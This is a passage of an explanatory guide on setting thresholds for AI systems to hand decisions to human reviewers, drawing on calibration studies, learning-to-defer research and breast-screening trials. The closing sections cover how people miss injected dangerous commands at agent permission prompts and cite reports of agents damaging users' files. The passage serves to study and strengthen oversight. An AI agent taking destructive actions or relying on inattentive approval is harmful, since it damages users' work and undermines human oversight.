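| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost statement only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
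| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs and giving a model time to reason works clearly better than doing either alone, though the runs with longer reasoning used only 50 cases per condition. With both, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples, worked much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. Afterwards it made the right choice in nearly 100% of cases, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. But when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint on two of the datasets, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. This did little harm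 when the cost ratio was so extreme that almost any accuracy led to the same choice, but at a ratio of four, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The training taught the model to apply a threshold but not to estimate its own reliability. Software can compare two numbers without training, so I would take the model's score, correct it against labelled cases, and compare it with the threshold in ordinary code.

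### Stronger models

Stronger models than these eight are available and can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer ones were not reliably better than older ones.

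A good result on one test doesn't always carry over to the next. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was again almost perfectly calibrated, with 83.8% accuracy and a mean confidence of 83.8%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was in a group of models whose mean confidence was 99% to 100%, although they got only 56% to 72% of answers right. A firm that had chosen Gemini for its ConfidenceBench score would have been badly misled on these questions. Published results can help a firm decide which models to try, but it still needs its own reliability table.

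### Reading a threshold off the risk–coverage curve

A firm can also set the threshold without correcting the scores, as long as they rank cases well. It lines up its labelled cases from the highest score to the lowest and works out what would happen if the system handled only the top 10% alone, then the top 20%, and so on. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system handles alone, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. Plotting one against the other gives a risk–coverage curve. For the invoice agent, the points on the curve are:

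| Lowest score the agent pays without review | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 80% | 0.50% |
| 0.97 | 90% | 0.78% |
| 0.93 | 96% | 1.17% |
| 0.80 | 99% | 1.74% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 2.22% |

If all the scores in the first column were too high, or were on a scale from 1 to 10, the other two columns would stay the same. The 1% limit from the earlier example falls between the second and third rows.

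The curve shows the average error rate over everything the system handles, but minimising cost depends on the error rate among the cases being added. Going from 90% coverage to 96% avoids 600 reviews and raises the selective risk only from 0.78% to 1.17%. But those 600 invoices contain 42 errors, a rate of 7%. With an $8 review and a $200 loss per error, review saves money whenever the error rate is above 4%, so the firm should stop at 90%.

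The curve can also show that a system with a respectable AUROC still leaves many wrong answers unreviewed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) answer hard research questions by searching the web. The confidence that the models stated with their final answers had an average AUROC of 0.85. If a person had reviewed every answer below 90% confidence, they would have seen 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the answers they reviewed would have been wrong. But because the models failed on about 62% of the questions, roughly a third of the unreviewed answers would also have been wrong, by my arithmetic. That fraction is approximate because I calculated it from averages over 15 combinations of model and question set.

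### Putting a limit on the error rate

The shape of a curve drawn from a few hundred cases depends partly on chance, and a threshold chosen because it did well on those cases will tend to do worse on new ones. A firm that has promised to keep its error rate below some limit therefore needs a threshold whose measured error rate is below that limit by some margin.

The simplest method is to fix the threshold, take a random sample of *n* cases that the system would handle alone, and have people check them all. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So if people find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes 600 cases with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. If people find one error, the bound rises to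 about 4.7/*n*, and a limit of 0.5% then requires about 950 cases.

Even a system with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 cases without a mistake, so the firm should plan for a larger sample that allows a few errors. It also can't try ten thresholds on the same 600 cases and keep whichever produces no errors, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. One remedy is to start with the strictest threshold and work down in a fixed order, stopping at the first one that fails. The 95% confidence still holds for the last one that passed.

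*Conformal risk control* chooses the threshold and provides a guarantee in a single step. As *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes it, the method controls the expected value of a loss that has an upper limit and moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Missed escalations fit this description. Count 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or escalates. Raising the threshold can then only reduce the total. If the system would have made *k* such errors on *n* labelled cases, the firm picks the lowest threshold for which

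$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where *α* is the error rate it will accept. The extra 1 on top treats the next case, whose outcome nobody knows yet, as if it were an error. With 1,000 labelled invoices and a limit of 1%, the firm can lower the threshold until the agent would have made nine wrong payments, but not ten.

The method works with any confidence score, however badly calibrated, although a poor score will lead to many escalations. It also requires future cases to come from the same mix as the labelled ones. The guarantee covers wrong payments as a share of all invoices, including those that go to the accountants. If the agent handles only 60% of invoices alone, a limit of 1% overall allows up to 1.7% among the payments it makes itself. The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples that the firm might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that lets wrong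 payments exceed the limit. To be 95% confident of staying under 1% at a threshold fixed in advance, the firm could accept only four wrong payments in a sample of 1,000, not nine.

Guaranteeing a limit on errors can remove much of the benefit of automation. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compared ten methods on a stream of exam questions with error limits of 20% to 30%. It required the running error rate to stay under the limit at all times, which is stricter than the standard guarantee. At the 30% limit, only the paper's own method met this requirement while letting the model answer more than half the questions. It let the model act 5.5 times as often as conformal risk control did. The comparison favours a method built for the stricter requirement, but it shows how much a system's caution can depend on the kind of guarantee a firm asks for.

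### Tasks with many steps

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take 50 steps, and a threshold that suits a single decision can make it hand over far too often. Suppose the score falls below the threshold on 1% of the steps in tasks that would have gone well. If these false alarms are independent, a 50-step task has a 60.5% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) of avoiding them all, so the agent would needlessly interrupt about 39% of such tasks. To keep that to 1% of tasks, false alarms could occur on only one step in 5,000. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so they affect fewer tasks than this calculation implies, and a firm can't reliably work out the right rate per step from the rate per task.

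The remedy is to set the threshold using whole tasks. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A small, cheap model starts each task and hands over to a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, if its uncertainty gets too high. No person is involved, but the statistics are the same. The method calculates uncertainty by comparing the small model's internal activity at each step with its activity in earlier tasks that succeeded or failed. The researchers then run the small model on a set of reference tasks, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that the desired share of these maximum scores lies above it. With 200 reference tasks and a target of 10%, for example, the threshold would fall between the 20th and 21st highest maximums. If the score measures confidence instead of uncertainty, the same method uses each task's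 lowest score.

Wang and colleagues also check tasks before the first step and send hopeless ones straight to the stronger model. If this check escalates 10% of tasks and the overall target is 40%, the later threshold should escalate a third of the remaining 90%.

With one of the small models, LEASH escalated 64% of tasks and completed 74%, compared with 62% when the same share of tasks went to Opus 5 at random. Opus 5 alone completed 73%. Only part of LEASH's gain came from choosing the right moments to hand over. LEASH also monitors the stronger model after the handover, and without that monitoring LEASH completed 68%. The score used during a task was a weak predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.6 in the two models for which Wang and colleagues report it.

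Their threshold controls how many tasks the agent escalates, not how many of those escalations are needless. To escalate no more than 5% of the tasks the agent can complete correctly, a firm could apply the same method only to reference tasks that the agent completed correctly on its own, and set the threshold so that 5% of them would trigger it. The reference tasks should be about as long as the real ones, since a longer task has more chances to produce an extreme score.

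Multiplying the confidence of each step doesn't give the confidence for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps both depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%. But if both steps need heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. For 50 steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) avoids the problem by defining the confidence at each step as the chance that the whole task will succeed. This confidence is also easier to check, because there may be many acceptable ways to take a step but usually only one verdict on the finished task.

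Such scores are least reliable early on. Li and colleagues found that halfway through the research tasks, the models' stated confidence averaged 77%, but they went on to succeed 31% of the time. No signal tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. The models kept switching lines of search (8.5 times per task on one set of questions), so their confidence halfway through often concerned an approach they later dropped. On programming tasks, where earlier steps leave lasting changes, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

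Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern. Agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work, though not always by a significant margin. Some agents predicted success 77% of the time and achieved it 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the work was correct, gave the best calibration. Because these results differ, and because Lin and colleagues found that pooling the stages can hide overconfidence that appears only late, a firm should build separate reliability tables for the start, middle and end of its own tasks.

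Other sources of confidence may be more reliable than asking the agent how confident it is. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, train a simple model to predict success from the pattern of an agent's confidence over a whole run, and report better calibration and ranking than earlier methods on eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that signals from inside the model gave the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task, but firms that rent a model over the internet usually can't see those signals. Both methods also work best with a complete run, which is too late to stop a payment the agent has already sent.

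The cost of the remaining steps matters too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which deals with a junior AI agent that can call on a senior one, adds it to the threshold. If *m* steps remain and each costs *s*, the agent should escalate when

$$p<1-h-\frac{c}{L}+\frac{ms}{L}$$

With a perfect reviewer, an $8 review, a $200 loss and steps that cost 10 cents each, the threshold is 0.98 with 40 steps to go and 0.96 at the end. A higher threshold early on makes sense, since there is no point in paying for 40 more steps if someone else will have to redo the work. But it makes the agent most cautious at the stage where its confidence was least informative in Li and colleagues' research tasks. For tasks that only gather information, it is probably better to let the agent finish and check its confidence in the final answer before anyone acts on it. If a task includes a payment or a deletion,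 the check has to come before that step, using whatever score is available.

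## Sending people the cases they judge better

A well-calibrated score of 0.85 means that the software gets about 15% of such cases wrong, but it doesn't show whether a person would do better. With the invoice costs used earlier ($200 for a wrong payment and $8 for a review), paying at 0.85 confidence costs $30 on average. Suppose the score is low because the scan is smudged, and an accountant who can ring the supplier gets 97% of these invoices right. Escalating then costs $14, which is $8 for the review plus 3% of $200. But if the score is low because of foreign tax rules the accountant rarely handles, they might get only 80% right. Escalating then costs $48, and the firm is better off letting the software pay.

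At this confidence, review is worthwhile only if the accountant is right more than 89% of the time. The cost rule is the same as before, except that the reviewer's error rate *h* now depends on the case.

A single confidence threshold works if *h* is about the same everywhere. It also works reasonably well if people have their biggest advantage on the cases that are hardest for the software, which can happen when they have information the software lacks. But some cases are hard for everyone. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would pass those cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse than the model at spotting them.

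### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues call their solution *learning to defer*: training a system to choose between its own answer and a person's by predicting which is likelier to be right. They train it to minimise the loss of the whole arrangement, including the person's mistakes. In simplified notation, the total loss over past cases is

$$\sum_i\left[(1-s_i)\,\ell_M(i)+s_i\,\ell_H(i)+s_i\,\gamma\right]$$

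Here *s* is 0 if the model answers case *i* and 1 if it passes it on, *ℓ_M* and *ℓ_H* are the losses from the model's answer and the human's, and *γ* is a fixed penalty for passing a case on. Training adjusts both the model's answers and when it passes cases on. If the human's loss is the same on every case, passing a case on always adds the same loss, and the method reduces to the kind of rejection Chow studied.

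Real records of human decisions were hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated the human. One test used data on whether criminal defendants reoffended. A second neural network stood in for the judge and received a piece of information about each defendant that the model did not. The researchers then reversed this network's decisions 30% of the time for defendants younger than average. The simulated judge was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combinations of the two did better than either alone. These combinations sent the judge more of the older defendants' cases, which it assessed reliably, and fewer of the younger defendants' cases.

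Such an objective is hard to train on directly because a tiny adjustment to a model usually changes none of its decisions, so a count of errors gives the training algorithm no direction. Researchers instead minimise a smoother substitute, which may have a different best solution. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a loss extending the earlier method to many categories has this flaw. When they tried it on photographs, the system learned never to defer, because the model's loss fell towards zero during training while the human's stayed constant.

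They replaced it with a *consistent* loss. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the ideal choice on every case. The method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, so a system that sorts photographs into ten categories has eleven outputs, which add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

$$-\log t_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log t_{\text{defer}}$$

where *y* is the right answer, *m* is the person's answer, and each *t* is an output. The second term counts only if the person was right. Training therefore pushes up the output for the right answer and, where the person also got it right, the output for deferring.

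If the person has a chance *q* of being right, the ideal output for each answer is its probability divided by 1 + *q*, and the ideal output for deferring is *q* divided by 1 + *q*. For the smudged invoice, the software's best answer gets 0.85/1.97, or 0.43, and deferring gets 0.97/1.97, or 0.49, so the invoice goes to the accountant. For the foreign tax invoice, the best answer gets 0.47 and deferring gets 0.44, so the software pays it.

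This version leaves out the $8 cost of review, so it would escalate an invoice to an accountant who was 86% reliable, spending $8 to save $2. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the deferral cost more generally, as a charge for each mistake the expert makes plus a fixed fee for consulting them. Setting the charge to $200 and the fee to $8 gives the invoice rule.

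The main argument for training the model and the deferral rule together is that the model can concentrate on cases that people get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tested this by restricting both to straight-line rules, which were too simple to fit all the cases. Joint training did 6.4 percentage points better than a method that estimated the model's and the human's accuracy separately and then compared them. With a more capable model and 50,000 photographs, the advantage was only about one point, so joint training should matter less to a firm that already has a strong model.

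### What the records of human decisions must contain

For each past case, a firm needs the information the software had, the reviewer's decision, and the right answer. The right answer has to come from somewhere other than the reviewer's decision, such as a later complaint from the supplier or a second check. Otherwise, reviewers will always appear to be right.

Like a calibration sample, the records have to include cases above the current threshold. They also need more than a few decisions for each type of case. An accountant who gets 19 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%, so the firm can't tell whether the accountant reaches the 89% needed at a confidence of 0.85. With 97 right out of 100, the low end of the range is above 89%, and the firm can escalate with some assurance.

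Few organisations have human decisions on every case, but a model can predict where people would make mistakes on some of the rest. Mozannar and Sontag had labels from 50 people for each of 10,000 photographs and sampled from those labels to simulate a typical person. They used half of the photographs to train a model that predicts when such a person makes a mistake, then applied it to 50,000 photographs without human labels. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for one using separately trained confidence estimates and 95.2% for the simulated person alone.

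To get the extra accuracy, the person had to handle about 48% of the photographs, up from 21% with the separate estimates. That is about 23 more reviews for each error avoided. At $8 a review, avoiding an error this way would cost about $185, so if an error costs $200, the improvement would save only about $15 per error.

A new employee has no record of past decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest training on many people's decisions, since people tend to make some of the same mistakes. This seems a reasonable starting point, although it can't identify a new accountant who knows foreign tax law.

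Average accuracy isn't enough to judge how well an AI system and a human reviewer work together. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, software for flagging offensive tweets wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. The gap for a simulated human reviewer was 3 points. But when the system passed cases to this reviewer by comparing confidence scores, the combined gap was 44.9 points. A firm should therefore measure errors for each group after combining the two, even if it has already checked each one separately.

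### Sharing cases among several reviewers

Choosing the best reviewer for each case separately breaks down when the best one is busy. In this invented example, Maria is better than Tom at both kinds of invoice:

| | Domestic invoices | Foreign invoices |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria** | 97% right | 98% right |
| **Tom** | 96% right | 90% right |

Suppose 100 domestic and 100 foreign invoices need review, and each accountant has time for 100. If the domestic invoices arrive first and all go to Maria, Tom gets the foreign ones, and they make 13 mistakes in total. If Tom reviews the domestic invoices and Maria the foreign ones, they make six. Maria is better at both kinds, but she prevents more mistakes by reviewing the foreign invoices, where Tom is weakest.

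Limited time also changes which cases the software should escalate. An invoice at 0.50 confidence is a poor use of the last free slot if the reviewer would be right only 55% of the time. Reviewing it reduces the expected loss by $10, compared with $24 for the smudged invoice at 0.85. If all reviews take equally long, the slots should go to the cases where review reduces the expected loss most.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that makes such assignments for fraud analysts. One model estimates whether an application to open a bank account is fraudulent. A second estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. An optimisation program then assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's work, to get the best expected result without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The second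 model covers the whole team, so it can learn from past cases that only one analyst reviewed. Earlier methods for several reviewers generally assumed that everyone had judged every case.

Alves and colleagues tested this approach on synthetic applications based on anonymised real ones. In the central scenario, accepting a fraudster cost about 18 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. Their system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, the researchers simulated all nine analysts and made their error rates depend on the details of each case. The software itself had to decide only about a tenth of the flagged applications, so the result is mostly about choosing between analysts. How much a real team would gain depends on how much its members' strengths differ.

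The researchers also chose to train the fraud model separately from the assignment rule. A model trained to leave hard cases to people gets worse at those cases, but still has to handle them when people are off sick. For most firms, this seems to matter more than the accuracy gained from joint training. Many firms rent a model they can't retrain, but they can still build a separate model of their own reviewers.

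Newer theoretical work addresses related problems. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025), cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), covers missing human decisions and how to control each expert's workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers teams whose membership changes, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) explores alternatives to treating deferral as an extra answer.

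### Evidence from medicine

Breast screening is a good place to test these ideas because many programmes already pay for two opinions. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may follow, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system with two thresholds on past German mammograms. Below the lower threshold, the AI reports an examination as normal. The radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's opinion, but gets a warning after calling an examination normal if the AI's score is above the upper threshold. These are the results for two screening sites that the researchers had not used in training:

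| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, with decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist overall but better on the examinations where it was most confident. Combining the two therefore worked better than using either alone, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist. With looser settings, it cleared 74%. The radiologist's false alarms still fell, but the combination detected slightly fewer cancers than the radiologist alone (86.8%), a difference that could be due to chance.

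This was a retrospective simulation in which Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic normal report and every warning. They also counted only cancers that screening had found, so the percentages leave out cancers that both original readers missed. Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the work.

CoDoC (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) uses a diagnostic AI's confidence scores to choose between the AI's opinion and the clinician's. Its evaluation was also retrospective. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The combined system needed 74% to 92% fewer assessments by radiologists. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer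 algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds a measure of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. When detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the system deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same score on a measure that combines missed diagnoses and false alarms.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women attending screening to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

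The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final rates, and NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* gives the counts:

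| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. AI support met this standard, since the estimate was a 12% fall, with a plausible range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, although NDTV reported that the AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The reduction in work is much clearer, as radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

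The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours that radiologists caught early, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help to show which explanation is right.

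MASAI is strong evidence that an AI score can direct radiologists' time without making screening worse, at least under the trial's conditions. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists some of these conditions: one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial can't show that software can safely clear women without a radiologist. The score also didn't estimate how well a particular radiologist would do on a particular case. The evidence that modelling the reviewer improves decisions still comes from simulations and past records.

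### Whether people judge escalated cases differently

Past records may be a poor guide because people can behave differently once they know a case was escalated. An accountant who sees "software unsure" may look harder for a problem and block a good invoice. If the screen also shows the software's answer, the accountant may simply agree with it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* notes that showing AI results can bias radiologists without their realising it, though senior radiologists may stick to their own view.

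The mix of cases that radiologists read also changes. The simulation by Leibig and colleagues used decisions that radiologists had recorded in normal work, where most examinations were healthy and easy. If the AI cleared 63% of examinations and the rest contained about 97% of the cancers, which was roughly the aim, cancer would be 2.6 times as common in the examinations radiologists read as in normal work. They might become more alert, or they might call more healthy women back. Hiding the AI's opinion wouldn't prevent this, because radiologists would still know that the AI had not cleared the examination.

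A drop in the accountant's accuracy matters more when the case is close to the threshold. At 0.85 confidence, the accountant's accuracy on smudged invoices could fall from 97% to 90% and escalation would still save $2. At 0.90 confidence, paying without escalating costs only $20 on average, so the accountant has to be right at least 94% of the time, and a drop from 97% to 93% would make escalation a mistake.

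MASAI's results are somewhat reassuring, because they include any effect the scores and marks had on radiologists, and the AI group didn't have meaningfully more false alarms than the other group. But the radiologists received the marks along with the new division of work, so the trial can't separate the two effects. Extra suspicion of high-risk examinations could also have cancelled out reduced suspicion of the others. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in another study, ScreenTrustCAD, couldn't see the AI's results. The AI acted as an independent third reader and could send an examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' first two opinions independent, but it doesn't reduce the amount they have to read.

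The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on accuracy figures from before the handover existed, but a firm can still estimate its accountants' accuracy by measuring how they do on invoices that reach them through the real queue, on the real screen. When reviewers see the software's score, the reviewer model that Alves and colleagues designed can also take that score as an input and learn how it affects them.

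A firm can measure the effect of the label by showing the software's confidence on a random half of escalated invoices and giving no reason for the escalation on the other half. About 500 invoices in each half would give it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 97% to 93%. To measure the effect of the changed mix of invoices, it could add randomly chosen invoices that the software would have paid to the accountants' queue, without marking them as different. Adding 50 a week would cost $400 in reviews, and would also show how accurate the accountants are on invoices they would otherwise never see.

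## Keeping escalations within what reviewers can attend to

As the first invoice example showed, raising the threshold can let more wrong payments through if accountants look less closely when they have more to check. The cost formula doesn't account for this because it assumes every escalation gets the same quality of review.

### Why reviewers miss more as escalations rise

Part of the problem is how long reviewers have been working. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of experiments in which people watch for occasional brief signals. N. H. Mackworth found in 1948 that people detect fewer signals after the first half hour. The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Researchers still disagree about the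 cause. People may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking for a while.

These experiments apply better to a supervisor watching an agent than to an accountant, who can look at an invoice for as long as they like. But people also miss rare things when they work at their own pace. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%.

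Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar gap among breast radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. With these included, about 1% of examinations showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read only those 100 examinations in one session, so half of the examinations showed cancer, and they missed 12%. The second reading took place in a laboratory and affected no patients, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

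Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the published average is too high. All the comparisons involved visual searches, and nobody has shown that the numbers apply to reading invoices or computer commands.

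Raising an escalation threshold makes errors a smaller share of the queue, because the system is more likely to have got the added cases right. In the first invoice example, 25 of the 60 invoices (42%) escalated at a threshold of 80% were wrong, compared with 36 of 200 (18%) at 95%. The accountant therefore has more to read and less reason to expect a problem in any one invoice. The reverse happens when software clears the easy mammograms, because cancer is more common among those left. One worry is that this might change how radiologists read, and the results from Evans and colleagues suggest that they would miss fewer cancers. However, software that makes cancer 2.6 times as common changes the mix far less than the increase from 1% to 50% in their study.

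When most alarms need no action, hospital staff may silence or ignore them and notice real problems late. Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Counts vary a lot, partly because an alarm can be accurate and still need no action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one count in which only 15.3% were false. In a survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a patient whose blood pressure dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the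 alarm, so staff noticed the drop late.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much information to process, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it repeatedly. These causes need different remedies. For example, an overloaded accountant needs fewer invoices of any kind, while one who has approved the same supplier's odd invoice format 40 times needs the software to stop flagging that format.

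### What people catch at a permission prompt

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most of its users to approve each command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of this approval step with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task and answered permission prompts. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while a classifier, a separate AI model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

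The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

A second check adds little if it misses nearly everything that the first one missed. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, provided the testers behaved the same way.

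Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But tiredness within the session can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers were already approving about five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have differed in other ways.

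Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a study environment, where they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer with two years of their own work at risk would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how much such a person would catch. The study is better evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among dozens of routine ones.

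Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier replaces the prompts. The comparison covers real projects, but users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures exclude harm in unflagged sessions.

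Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* likewise notes that clinicians who override an alert may be making a sound decision because the alert is useless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals can come from habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as permission to stop asking.

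The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They are clearly willing to say no when they can judge what the agent intends to do. But many of those rejections are probably requests for a different approach, so they don't show that people would catch a dangerous step buried in a plan.

Even a reviewer who isn't tired can't judge some prompts properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the code inside will do. Reducing the number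 of prompts gives users less reason to turn on automatic approval, but it doesn't add the information missing from the prompts that remain.

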